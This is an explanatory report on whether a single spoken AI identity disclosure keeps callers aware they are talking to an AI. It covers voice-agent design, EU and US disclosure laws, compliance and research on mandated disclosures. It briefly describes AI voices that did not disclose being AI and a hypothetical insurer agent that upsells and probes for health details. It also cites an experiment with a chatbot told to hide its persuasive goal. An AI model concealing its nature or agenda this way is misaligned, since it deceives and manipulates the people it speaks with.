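# Do AI identity disclosures last through a long voice conversation?

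## What an AI identity disclosure is, and what it means for one to last

An AI identity disclosure is a statement that one's conversation partner is an AI system, not a human. Laws increasingly require one, including Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, criticize both laws for offering little guidance on what a reliable disclosure looks like in live conversation. Companies often comply with an opening disclosure, a single sentence at the start of a call or session. How long that sentence keeps people aware that they are talking to an AI is a separate question, and it is harder to answer for speech than for text.

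Suppose a woman calls her travel insurer about a holiday she had to cancel, and a fluent, friendly voice answers, "Hi, I'm an AI assistant with the claims team. What happened?" The disclosure is over within the first five seconds of a twenty-five-minute call.

At minute 1 of a call to her insurer, a customer can probably say that she is talking to an AI, unless she missed the disclosure while looking for her policy number. She talks in clipped phrases, as she would to a phone menu. By minute 10 she is explaining that her father collapsed the week before the flight, and the voice murmurs "mhmm" in the right places. If she heard the disclosure and her husband asked who was on the line, she would still answer "the insurer's AI thing", but that knowledge may not affect how she talks. At minute 25 the voice recommends a more expensive policy for next year and asks, in passing, for her father's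 diagnosis. She may never have registered the disclosure, she may know she is talking to an AI but not be thinking of it, or she may have it in mind and buy the policy anyway. A transcript of the call could look the same in all three cases.

### How the voice works, and why no label stays with it

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation in real time, by phone, app or device. Engineers build voice agents in two main ways. In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text, a language model composes a reply, and a synthesiser turns the reply into sound. Most practical systems still work like this, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), and because the stages run one after another, their delays add up. The other way is to use a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and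 produces audio. The newest of these are full-duplex, meaning they listen and speak at the same time. The model in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) can say "yeah" while the user is still talking.

Slow replies have tended to give machines away, and to some extent they still do. In human conversation, the most common gap between speakers is under 200 milliseconds. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recorded lines, in telephone-quality audio, to two cascades and to GPT-Live. The median wait for a proper answer ranged from 2.4 to 3.1 seconds. But according to GPT-Live's own timestamps, its reply began only 0.8 seconds after the line ended, and most of the remaining wait was the time the audio took to travel to OpenAI's service and back. Slow replies are therefore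 an unreliable cue for callers, because they depend partly on network delay.

Voice AI can also handle long calls. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI's system condenses the earlier part of a long conversation and switches to a fresh copy of the model without a break in the sound. The voice layer is cheap, at $0.05 a minute according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The insurer would pay $1.25 for it on a twenty-five-minute call, plus the cost of whatever model does the reasoning.

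A website can easily make a disclosure last by leaving the label on the screen. Character.AI, a companion app, shows "This is A.I." in small type in its chat window. As Gausen and colleagues point out, spoken interactions often have no visual interface that could show a cue from beginning to end, and a customer-service call has only the voice. Voice mode in an app does come with a screen, but the user's phone may well be in a pocket. A spoken disclosure lasts two seconds, and after that the listener has to remember it.

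### What counts as a disclosure

Several things resemble identity disclosures but serve a different purpose. A label on AI-generated content indicates that a model produced something, such as an image or article, but not whether the person encountering it is talking to an AI. For example, when a human telemarketer reads an AI-written script, the content is AI-generated but the listener is talking to a human.

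An inaudible watermark is a pattern that a developer hides in synthetic audio for software to find. Gausen and colleagues describe detection in streaming audio as an open challenge. Even with a perfect detector, some device would have to notify the caller, and that notice, not the watermark, would be the disclosure.

In practice, the most important distinction is between what a system is and what it is trying to achieve. The insurer's agent could truthfully say both "I'm an AI assistant" and "I have instructions to sell you an upgrade", but only the first is an identity disclosure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the two separately in a text-chat experiment with 1,500 UK adults, in which a chatbot argued for a policy over two to six turns. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice and 13.1 points with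 a prominent AI label. When people saw the label plus the bot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its persuasive goal, it moved them 6.3 points. The experiment used the EU's label for generated content as its identity disclosure. This probably didn't affect the results, because 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group, labelled or not, said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot.

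The purpose of a call also matters to the person receiving it. In *#38*, an issue of a newsletter about voice AI, Mehta (2026) describes having an assistant phone a friend and finding that the friend was told too little about why an agent was calling.

An identity disclosure is also a claim about who is speaking at that moment, and the speaker can change. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reported that Meta had been testing a feature of its Muse assistant in which call-centre workers placed calls on users' behalf, and that one tester learned only afterwards that a human had made the call. This reverses the usual mistake of taking an AI for a human, and the person mistaken was the user, not the business receiving the call. But a company that can route a call to either a human or a machine can also switch between them partway through, which would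 leave a disclosure made at the start out of date.

A disclosure can also come after the opening. A reminder repeats it during the conversation, at intervals or when something triggers it. Repeated reminders may lead to habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more they hear it. An audible marker, such as a tone or an audibly synthetic voice, signals AI without stating it in words, so strictly speaking it is not an identity disclosure. Disclosure on request is a truthful answer when the person asks whether they are talking to an AI. Gausen and colleagues want developers to build that answer into the model's behaviour, so that it depends less on the company running the service.

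Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the body that develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service, and the deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority. In the insurance call, the firm that built and sold the claims agent is the provider and the insurer is the deployer.

### Knowing it and thinking of it

Awareness means being able to say, when asked, that the partner is an AI, while salience means having that fact in mind when it should affect a decision. The woman on the phone has awareness when her husband puts his head round the door. It is much harder to find out whether she has salience at minute 25, partly because asking her what she is talking to reminds her that it is an AI.

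In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that turned people's typed remarks back into a therapist's questions. Berry and Ciston (2024) quote his 1967 account of his secretary, who had watched him work on it over a long period. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote, yet after a few typed sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum later concluded that even very short exposure to a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. His secretary certainly knew that ELIZA was a machine, but we can infer very little from her request about how salient that fact was as she typed. She may have lost sight of it and felt she was confiding in someone, or she may have been thinking clearly and not wanted her boss to read about her private troubles.

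Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to a machine, does not show that someone has forgotten it is a machine. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users who know that a chatbot is programmed and still attribute intentions to it. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that users of the companion app Replika stayed aware that it was artificial while feeling real emotional depth. Voice probably strengthens this tendency. In LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), the information-systems researcher Anuschka Schmitt argues that when a voice sounds human, people fall back on the patterns they use with other humans, even if they know it is a machine.

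People also differ in whether they know they are talking to an AI. An unaware caller is a person who would not know this without a disclosure, whichever side dialled. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, describes a Brisbane radio host who took a sales call from "Daniel" and needed several minutes to realise that Daniel was not a person. By the host's account, the system had not initially disclosed that it was an AI. A knowing user is a person who chose to talk to an AI and can say so if asked, such as someone who opens ChatGPT and taps the Voice button.

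The line between them is less firm than it looks. *RealityTest* (2026), another project from the AI Security Institute, gathered 356 reports, from a UK survey and from Reddit, of people who had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Of these, 302 came from customer service and similar dealings, and 47 from scams, dating and social media. The remaining seven concerned AI companions or therapy, where people had knowingly engaged an AI and later became unsure. The paper describes this as "awareness may fade". Seven reports are thin evidence of how often this happens, but they do show that people who know they are talking to an AI can lose that awareness during the conversation.

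### The argument in five premises

The claim that one opening disclosure protects people sounds like a single claim. It rests on a chain:

1. The deployer tells the person, through the agent, that the speaker is an AI.
2. The person takes it in.
3. The person keeps it in mind as the talk goes on.
4. The person responds differently because of it.
5. The different response prevents harm.

Whether a disclosure lasts depends mostly on whether the listener keeps in mind that she is talking to an AI. The opening disclosure has lasted to minute 25 if that fact is salient to the woman then, as she decides about the policy and the diagnosis. She needs at least to be aware of it, but awareness alone may not be enough.

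Any of the links can break while the others hold. Daniel wasn't told for several minutes. Kim (2026), in *"회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다"…채용담당자가 놀란 이유*, describes a call to a recruiter in South Korea, based on the recruiter's own post on a forum for office workers. The caller said straight away that it was a job applicant's AI assistant, but the recruiter had never had such a call, couldn't make sense of it at first, and only later looked up what the service was.

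The least likely step limits how many people a disclosure can protect, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 90 per cent of callers hear the disclosure, 90 per cent of those take it in, 60 per cent of those still have it in mind when it matters, and 30 per cent of those act differently because of it. Out of a thousand callers, about 146 would then behave differently (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.146). If half of those changes prevent harm, the disclosure protects 73 people.

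Telling every caller would raise the 0.15 only to 0.16, while doubling the share who act on the knowledge, from 0.3 to 0.6, would raise it to 0.29. If that share stays at 0.3, the result can't exceed 0.3 even if every other link is perfect, because a product of proportions can't exceed its smallest factor. A rule about the wording of the opening sentence mostly affects the links that are already at 0.9.

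The calculation is crude in at least two ways. It treats the opening disclosure as callers' only source of knowledge, though some will recognize the AI from how it sounds or ask. It also overstates the effect of disclosure on users who already know they are talking to an AI. For them, the first two links hold without an announcement, so the announcement should get credit only if it changes a later link. One can also argue that people are owed the truth about who is speaking even if it doesn't change what they do. That is a respectable reason to require disclosure, but it is a different claim from saying that disclosure protects them.

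### Four harms, and where each one breaks the chain

Where a disclosure's protection is most likely to fail depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. The main harms are deception or fraud, persuasion, sharing too much, and dependence.

Knowing that a voice is AI would be nearly enough to protect someone from deception or fraud. If a scammer uses a clone of a grandson's voice to demand ransom, the grandmother won't believe the story once she knows that she is listening to a machine. But the scammer won't tell her, and she may not be able to hear the difference herself. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants sorted recorded scam-call voices into human and AI with 37.5 per cent accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

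An insurer's AI agent might try to persuade a caller to buy a more expensive policy. Persuasion counts as a harm when the caller would object to the purpose behind it, or when it moves her to act against her interests, and plenty of it does neither. Even if she remembers that she is talking to an AI, she may well not respond differently. An argument for more cover sounds about as good from an AI as from a clerk, so she has no particular reason to discount it.

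Disclosure could even increase oversharing, as with the father's diagnosis. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* notes that people can come to prefer AI conversation because it is always available and doesn't judge them, which makes it feel like a safe place for sensitive subjects. Someone who thinks that way would respond to the disclosure by saying more. Some of that sharing will be good for them, depending on where the recording goes.

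Dependence builds over weeks and many sessions, mostly among users who know they are talking to an AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an analysis of 582 mental-health posts from Replika's Reddit community, in which some users treated the chatbot as though it had needs they had to meet, occasionally before their own. The posts are self-selected, so they show that this happens but not how often. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's conversations with companion chatbots, one participant said, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as though there was no one else. The participant was aware of talking to an AI while confiding in it, and that was part of what hurt, so a reminder would probably have added little.

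## What the law requires of a spoken disclosure, and whether companies comply

Laws on AI identity disclosure differ most in when they require it. Some require disclosure at the start of a conversation, some also require reminders, and some require disclosure only when the user asks. A customer calling her travel insurer might have a right to all three or to none, depending on where she lives and whether the law treats the insurer's AI agent as a companion or as customer service.

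### One notice at the start

The EU has the broadest rule. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that it tells them they are dealing with an AI. Article 50(5) adds that this information must be clear and distinguishable and reach the person by the first interaction at the latest, but neither paragraph mentions reminders.

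The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain what Article 50 requires in practice. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but the bodies that enforce Article 50 will probably start from them. For a phone line or a voice assistant, the Commission expects an explicit spoken statement at the beginning, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". It is not enough for the voice to call itself only an "assistant" or remark that the system "uses LLMs", or for the company to rely on a notice in the terms and conditions or a watermark that only software can detect. Tones can help people recognise an AI, particularly those with impaired sight, but the Commission does not consider them "sufficient by themselves".

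The Commission is less clear than it should be about whether a returning caller must hear the notice again. On Article 50(5), it asks for the notice at least once at the start of an interactive session, so a customer who calls on Monday and again on Thursday should hear it twice. Elsewhere it describes a single notification before the system's first interaction with a particular person, which a provider could read as once ever. The per-session reading fits the Commission's examples better, since one of them is "launching a conversation with a chatbot".

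Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act makes the provider of the claims agent, not the insurer that deploys it, responsible for ensuring that callers are told they are talking to an AI. The insurer would take on this duty if it had the agent built to order and ran it under its own name, because the Act would then count it as the provider. The Commission holds providers responsible for keeping people informed throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. This is awkward for the provider if an insurer rewrites the greeting and drops the disclosure, so a careful provider would not let its customers edit that line.

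A provider can skip the notice if the AI is obvious to a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, a standard from EU consumer law. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. The provider must show that it applies, there must be "almost no doubt left", and general awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. The more human the voice sounds, the weaker the provider's case. A provider cannot use the exception for a system open to the general public if the AI would be less obvious to some people, such as children, elderly people or people with cognitive disabilities. That excludes practically every customer phone line and most consumer apps, so even users who tap a Voice button knowing they will talk to an AI should get the notice. The Commission's examples of obvious cases are mostly tools for trained staff, home appliances with narrow functions, and characters in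 single-player video games.

According to the Commission, agents that contact other people on a user's behalf should disclose whom they are acting for as well as that they are AI. The assistant that called the South Korean recruiter disclosed both, but the call was still baffling at first.

Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount is the maximum, so a voice-agent start-up with €2 million in turnover faces a fine of at most €60,000.

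Utah's rule deals more directly with speech than any other American rule. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chapter covers people who provide services in a regulated occupation, meaning one that needs a licence or certificate and that the state's Department of Commerce regulates. If they use generative AI in a high-risk interaction, they must disclose this "verbally at the start of a verbal interaction". High-risk interactions include collecting health or financial data and giving medical, legal, financial or mental-health advice. The father's diagnosis is health data, but the travel insurer would probably fall outside this rule because Utah regulates insurance through a separate department.

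California's bot law, in operation since July 2019, is the best-known American disclosure statute, but it does little for a phone caller. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to interact with someone online with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot escapes liability, but the section imposes no general duty to disclose and does not specify when disclosure must happen. The law firm Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes the statute's definition of a bot as "an automated online account". That definition is hard to apply to a voice on a telephone line, though it might cover a voice agent inside an app.

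South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also requires companies to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI. Companies that don't can be fined up to 30 million won, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Because the duty is to users, and the recruiter who answered the phone was not using the assistant in any ordinary sense, it isn't clear that the Act required the assistant to identify itself.

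### Reminders, and how far apart they fall

The Commission regards one prominent notification as "likely to suffice in most instances". In riskier contexts, it considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" to keep people aware that they are interacting with an AI. These contexts include systems that interact with vulnerable people, conversations in which users may express distress, companions that people may become attached to, and areas with a higher risk of misleading people, such as financial, legal and health advice, complaints handling and insurance.

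The call to the travel insurer therefore qualifies on its subject alone, and again when the woman describes her father's collapse. For voice, the Commission recommends reminders "in longer interactions", particularly after an interruption or when the AI's role changes, but it doesn't define "longer" or set an interval. At minute 25 the agent stops handling a claim and starts selling a policy, which is arguably a change of role and would be a sensible place for a reminder. A provider that gave no reminder there could still argue that the Guidelines are not law and that Article 50 sets a deadline only for the first notice, and no court has settled the point.

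The Commission says Article 50(1) aims to keep people aware that they are dealing with an AI before and throughout the interaction, but the binding text requires disclosure only at the start. The Commission also warns providers against notices that are too frequent, because people stop noticing them.

American states have taken nearly the opposite approach. They specify the intervals between disclosures in hours, but mostly for companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Twelve states now have companion chatbot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine start in 2027.

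New York set the pattern of requiring a notice every three hours. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires an operator to notify the user at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, though the opening notice is required only once a day. The notice can be spoken or written. The full act, which the AI law archive AGORA reproduces as *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

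The notice was repeated more to keep users mindful that they were talking to an AI than to inform them of it. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* quotes Assemblymember Bores, who said that even people who are aware of the AI "start to treat it like it is a human". Bores thinks the reminder interrupts the growth of emotional attachment. Experiments would need to test whether it can, but the behavior Bores describes matches Weizenbaum's account of his secretary.

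The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in effect since January 2026, requires an operator to notify an adult only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion was human. The law firm Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) says that the statute does not explain how to apply that test, and suggests that companies disclose anyway. The operator must remind users every three hours that the companion is not human, and suggest a break, only if it knows they are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

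Other states have shortened the interval between notices for children. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a notice at the start, then every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Connecticut will use the same intervals, but Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) says operators can instead display a static written notice throughout the interaction. This works well for someone looking at the screen, but a user talking to a companion with the phone in a pocket would hear no disclosure, even though the operator had complied.

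Summaries of the other states' laws differ in places. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island as requiring a reminder every three hours for all users, and California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon as requiring it only for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* and Morrison Foerster both describe an hourly interval for minors in Georgia, as in Washington. The hourly figure is more likely because two independent accounts support it and only one differs.

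All these intervals are long compared with a conversation. A twenty-five-minute call ends before either an hourly or a three-hour reminder comes due. In New York, someone who talked to a companion for twenty-five minutes at a time, six times a day, could hear one notice in two and a half hours of talk. Only people in very long sessions hear the reminders, and they may well be the ones who need them most. In a conversation of ordinary length, people hear only the opening disclosure.

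The companion laws also do not cover the insurance call, whatever its length. Tobey and colleagues report that every companion law except Hawaii's has exceptions for business uses and other narrow functions. New York excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service. California does too, and also excludes stand-alone voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. Washington's exemption is slightly narrower. A customer-service bot loses it if the bot sustains a relationship across several interactions and produces outputs likely to stir emotion, but an insurer's claims line would rarely sustain such a relationship. In most of the United States, then, the laws that apply to service calls do not require reminders.

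Utah comes closest to an exception. Its consumer chapter protects a company from enforcement if its AI clearly discloses that it is an AI at the outset and "throughout the interaction". This safe harbour is optional, and the chapter does not define "throughout" for speech. The state's consumer protection division can write rules on it.

The Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025) section requires a mental-health chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before the user first gets access, and again at the start of an interaction if the user has been away for more than seven days. Someone who uses it every evening for a year would therefore get one notice, unless they asked, while someone who uses it every other week would get about twenty-six. This schedule makes more sense if the worry is that people forget between visits than if the worry is that frequent users grow dependent or lose track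 of what they are talking to, since those users get the fewest reminders.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft calls for AI reminders at first use, at a new login, and when the user shows signs of becoming over-dependent. It also says the service should prompt the user to pause after two hours. The dependence trigger could produce a reminder 10 minutes into a conversation, which no American interval can do, but it requires the service to monitor the user for signs of dependence, which reduces the user's privacy.

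### Answering when asked

Disclosure on request works at any point in a call, but the listener has to suspect something before she asks. The Commission requires providers to build in disclosure whenever someone asks about the system's nature, and also when the exchange gives reason to assume that the person is misled or confused about whether she is talking to an AI. If the woman at minute 25 said, "You must get so tired, doing this all day", she would not have asked anything, but a well-designed agent in Europe should probably tell her that it is an AI.

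In Utah she would have to ask more directly. For ordinary consumer transactions, Utah's law requires disclosure only if the individual makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether she is talking to a human or an AI. "Am I speaking to a real person?" should qualify, but the remark about being tired would not. Each violation carries an administrative fine of up to $2,500, and a court can impose a fine of up to the same amount and order the company to return money it received.

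Washington requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbots from claiming to be human, including when someone asks, and from producing any other output that conflicts with the disclosure. This matters in a long conversation because a later contradiction would undermine a notice given at the start. Tobey and colleagues call the provision the furthest-reaching of its kind because it protects all users, while several other states protect only minors.

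A 2025 California bill would have required bots to disclose that they were bots and to answer truthfully if later asked whether they were human (AGORA, *California AB 410*, 2025). It stalled in committee in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

Colorado may let operators wait until a child asks before disclosing that the service is AI. A fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) on the state's new law summarises the duty as disclosing "persistently, repetitively, or responsively" that a minor is interacting with AI. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026) let operators choose a permanent visible disclaimer, a notice at the start and every three hours, or a response to users who ask whether the service is human or sentient. That last option is hard to reconcile with MultiState's listing of Colorado as requiring a notice every three hours for all users.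 Rules that the state's attorney general proposed in August may clarify this.

New York's newest law regulates what chatbots say to minors instead of requiring a notice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits operators from giving minors a chatbot that, at any point in an interaction, suggests it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. It also prohibits flattery, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and the use of personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier. The definition covers sound as well as writing, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. These rules are less fragile than a notice because they don't depend on the child remembering anything, but they are also vaguer. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot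 behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A voice that murmurs "mhmm" and sounds concerned, for example, would be hard to classify.

The main laws compare as follows. Connecticut's penalties come from PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models*.

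| Law | People it covers | When disclosure is due | Reminder interval | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) and (5) | Anyone interacting directly with an AI system, unless the AI is obvious | By the first interaction; on request, under the Guidelines | None fixed; the Guidelines expect reminders in riskier contexts | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California bot law (2019) | People online whom a bot's user means to deceive over a sale or vote | No set time | None | None in the section itself |
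| California SB 243 (2026) | Companion chatbot users | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Three hours, known minors only | Private suits: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York companion law (2025) | AI companion users | Start of interaction, at most once a day | Three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York minors' law (January 2027) | Users under 18 | No notice; bans outputs that suggest the AI is human | None | Up to $25,000 per violation |
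| Utah, consumer transactions | Consumers | On a clear request | None | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Utah, regulated occupations | People receiving high-risk services | Start, aloud if the interaction is spoken | None | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225 (January 2027) | Companion chatbot users | Start of interaction | Three hours; one hour for minors | Action under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
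| Connecticut SB 5 (2027) | AI companion users | First interaction in 24 hours, or a permanent written notice | Three hours; one hour for minors | Up to $25,000 per violation involving minors; parents can sue |

### Calls that an AI places, and federal law

Almost none of the American rules in that table would cover a sales call like the one "Daniel" made in Brisbane, but an older US law on robocalls covers part of the gap. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A business therefore generally needs a person's consent before it has an AI voice call them, and it must identify itself at the start of the message. The business risks damages of $500 to $1,500 for each unlawful call.

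An AI caller that has consent could introduce itself as Hannah from the insurance company and meet both the consent and company name requirements without disclosing that it is an AI. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring AI callers to disclose themselves on each call, which its ruling had not done. The ruling has been weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act in private suits. The Act also concerns only calls that a business places, so it would not help the woman who dialled her insurer herself.

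An older California rule is stricter in one respect. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the failed bot bill, before an automatic dialling device plays its recording, a live person must say what the call is about and ask whether the listener agrees to hear it. Legislators wrote the rule for recorded messages, and it is uncertain whether it applies to an agent that composes its replies during the call. Still, it shows that a law can require a person to introduce a machine, which is a very clear form of spoken disclosure.

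Federal law could still override the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or a court can cancel a state statute. Comprehensive federal legislation had stalled by June 2026, according to MultiState, and in late October the Associated Press reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI. The state laws stand for now, and the governors of New York and California have continued to sign new ones.

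### Whether companies comply

There is hardly any published evidence on how often companies comply with these laws. Most of the laws are too new: New York's companion law took effect in November 2025, California's SB 243 in January 2026 and Article 50 in August 2026, and nine state laws have yet to take effect. California's bot law has been in force for seven years, but an outsider would struggle to audit compliance because a breach depends on what the person or company using the bot intended.

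Enforcement has not shown how often companies comply. The largest case so far is the suit that eight states brought against OpenAI in October 2026. According to the Associated Press, the states allege that ChatGPT violated their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. These allegations are broader than a missing notice, concern only one company, and don't include a count of how many callers or users heard a disclosure.

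The new laws also don't require companies to report how many notices they issued or whether the notices arrived on time. From July 2027, operators in California must tell the state every year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, and Washington operators must publish a similar figure. A separate law that California's governor signed in September requires chatbot developers to submit to independent audits on children's safety, and those audits might eventually cover disclosure.

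Outsiders can test compliance, but it is slow. Checking a single three-hour reminder takes a conversation of more than three hours with an adult's account and, in several states, another with a child's. The tester could itself be a voice agent. At OpenAI's price of $0.05 a minute, the voice layer for a three-hour conversation costs $9. Service calls are harder to test because an auditor must first establish that the voice on the line is an AI. When a company doesn't disclose this, the auditor hears a fluent voice that might belong to a person, so a simple survey of calls would tend to miss the violations.

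Compliance has been measured for another disclosure law, New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to publish a bias audit and notify the candidates. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, researchers from Cornell, Data & Society and Consumer Reports had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 and notices from 13, under 5 per cent in each case. Most of the others may have broken no law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool influences decisions enough to count. The study's title refers to the resulting problem that an outsider cannot tell an employer that ignored the rule from one that concluded it was exempt.

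Several AI disclosure laws leave companies to judge whether they must disclose. An operator in California decides whether a reasonable person would be misled, and one in Connecticut applies a similar test. In the EU, the provider decides whether it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. It must be able to demonstrate this, and the Commission has left it little discretion. New York's three-hour rule has no such test, which should make it the easiest of these laws to audit.

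Local Law 144 also shows how a regulator that waits for complaints can miss violations. New York's State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received two complaints in two years. Job applicants rarely know that an algorithm rejected them. Similarly, a caller can't complain about a missing disclosure unless she finds out some other way that she was talking to an AI. The AI Act gives anyone with grounds to suspect a violation the right to complain to an authority, but this will mostly help people who already know they were talking to an AI.

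The comparison probably makes voice agents look worse than they are. A bias audit costs money and can embarrass the employer, while an opening disclosure takes a few seconds and can be in the agent's script from launch. Compliance with such an easy rule should be well above 5 per cent. Nobody has measured whether it reaches the 90 per cent in the invented figures for the five-link chain.

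## Why mandated disclosures often fail

Even if every company complied, an opening disclosure might protect few people, because laws that require companies to disclose information have a poor record. Two American law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider, have made the fullest case against such laws. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred statutes requiring disclosures in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, and reviewed the research on whether such rules work. They concluded that the rules regularly fail, and they maintained that view in the 2011 published version and a 2014 book.

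They criticize rules that require one party to give another a standard set of information before a complex and unfamiliar decision, such as choosing a mortgage or a cancer treatment. They accept that very simple information can sometimes help, which matters here because "I'm an AI assistant" is about as simple as a disclosure can be.

### What each party has to get right

One argument for why mandated disclosures often fail is that they depend on lawmakers, companies and readers each completing several steps, just as an opening disclosure prevents harm only if each of five steps succeeds.

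For a mandated disclosure to work, lawmakers have to pick a problem that needs regulating, be right that information will solve it, choose what to disclose and word the rule clearly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think political incentives push them towards too many disclosures that are too broad. Legislators tend to act after a misfortune makes the news, and disclosure is the easy response because it costs the government almost nothing and hardly anyone opposes it. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, the model for most later consumer-credit law, 92 to 0.

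Companies and professionals then have to work out what the rule requires, gather the information and present it. A doctor required to mention aspirin's significant side effects has more than twenty to choose from. The Federal Reserve's rules on lending disclosures became so intricate that the pamphlets it wrote to help lenders comply broke those rules. Some companies also have reasons to comply badly.

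Readers have the hardest task because they must notice the information, understand it, remember it and use it to make better decisions. Remembering it is difficult in itself. In studies of informed consent, patients correctly recalled about a third of the basic information when researchers asked open questions, and about half when the questions were multiple choice.

Lawmakers and companies avoid most of this trouble with an AI identity disclosure, because there is only one fact to convey and the company already knows it. A company may still wrongly decide that the rule doesn't apply to it, but once it discloses, nearly all of the remaining difficulty is on the listener's side.

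### People don't read, and there is too much to read

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Because comparing products online takes almost no effort, the researchers concluded that shoppers were put off by the effort of reading and understanding the terms, not of finding them.

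A voice agent's opening sentence avoids this problem, since nobody has to click on anything to hear it. But listeners can still miss what is said. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare taking in spoken information to following a foreign language you know moderately well. While you puzzle out one word, the speaker moves several words ahead, whereas a reader can go back. They also describe a paramedic who saw a doctor's mouth moving as he told her she had cancer but could not process most of the words. The woman calling her travel insurer about her father's collapse is under less strain, but she is not at her most attentive either.

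Disclosures can also overload the people who do read them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who asked expert handicappers to predict horse races using 5, 10, 20 or 40 pieces of information about the horses. Their predictions were as accurate with 5 pieces as with 40, but the extra information made them more confident and less consistent.

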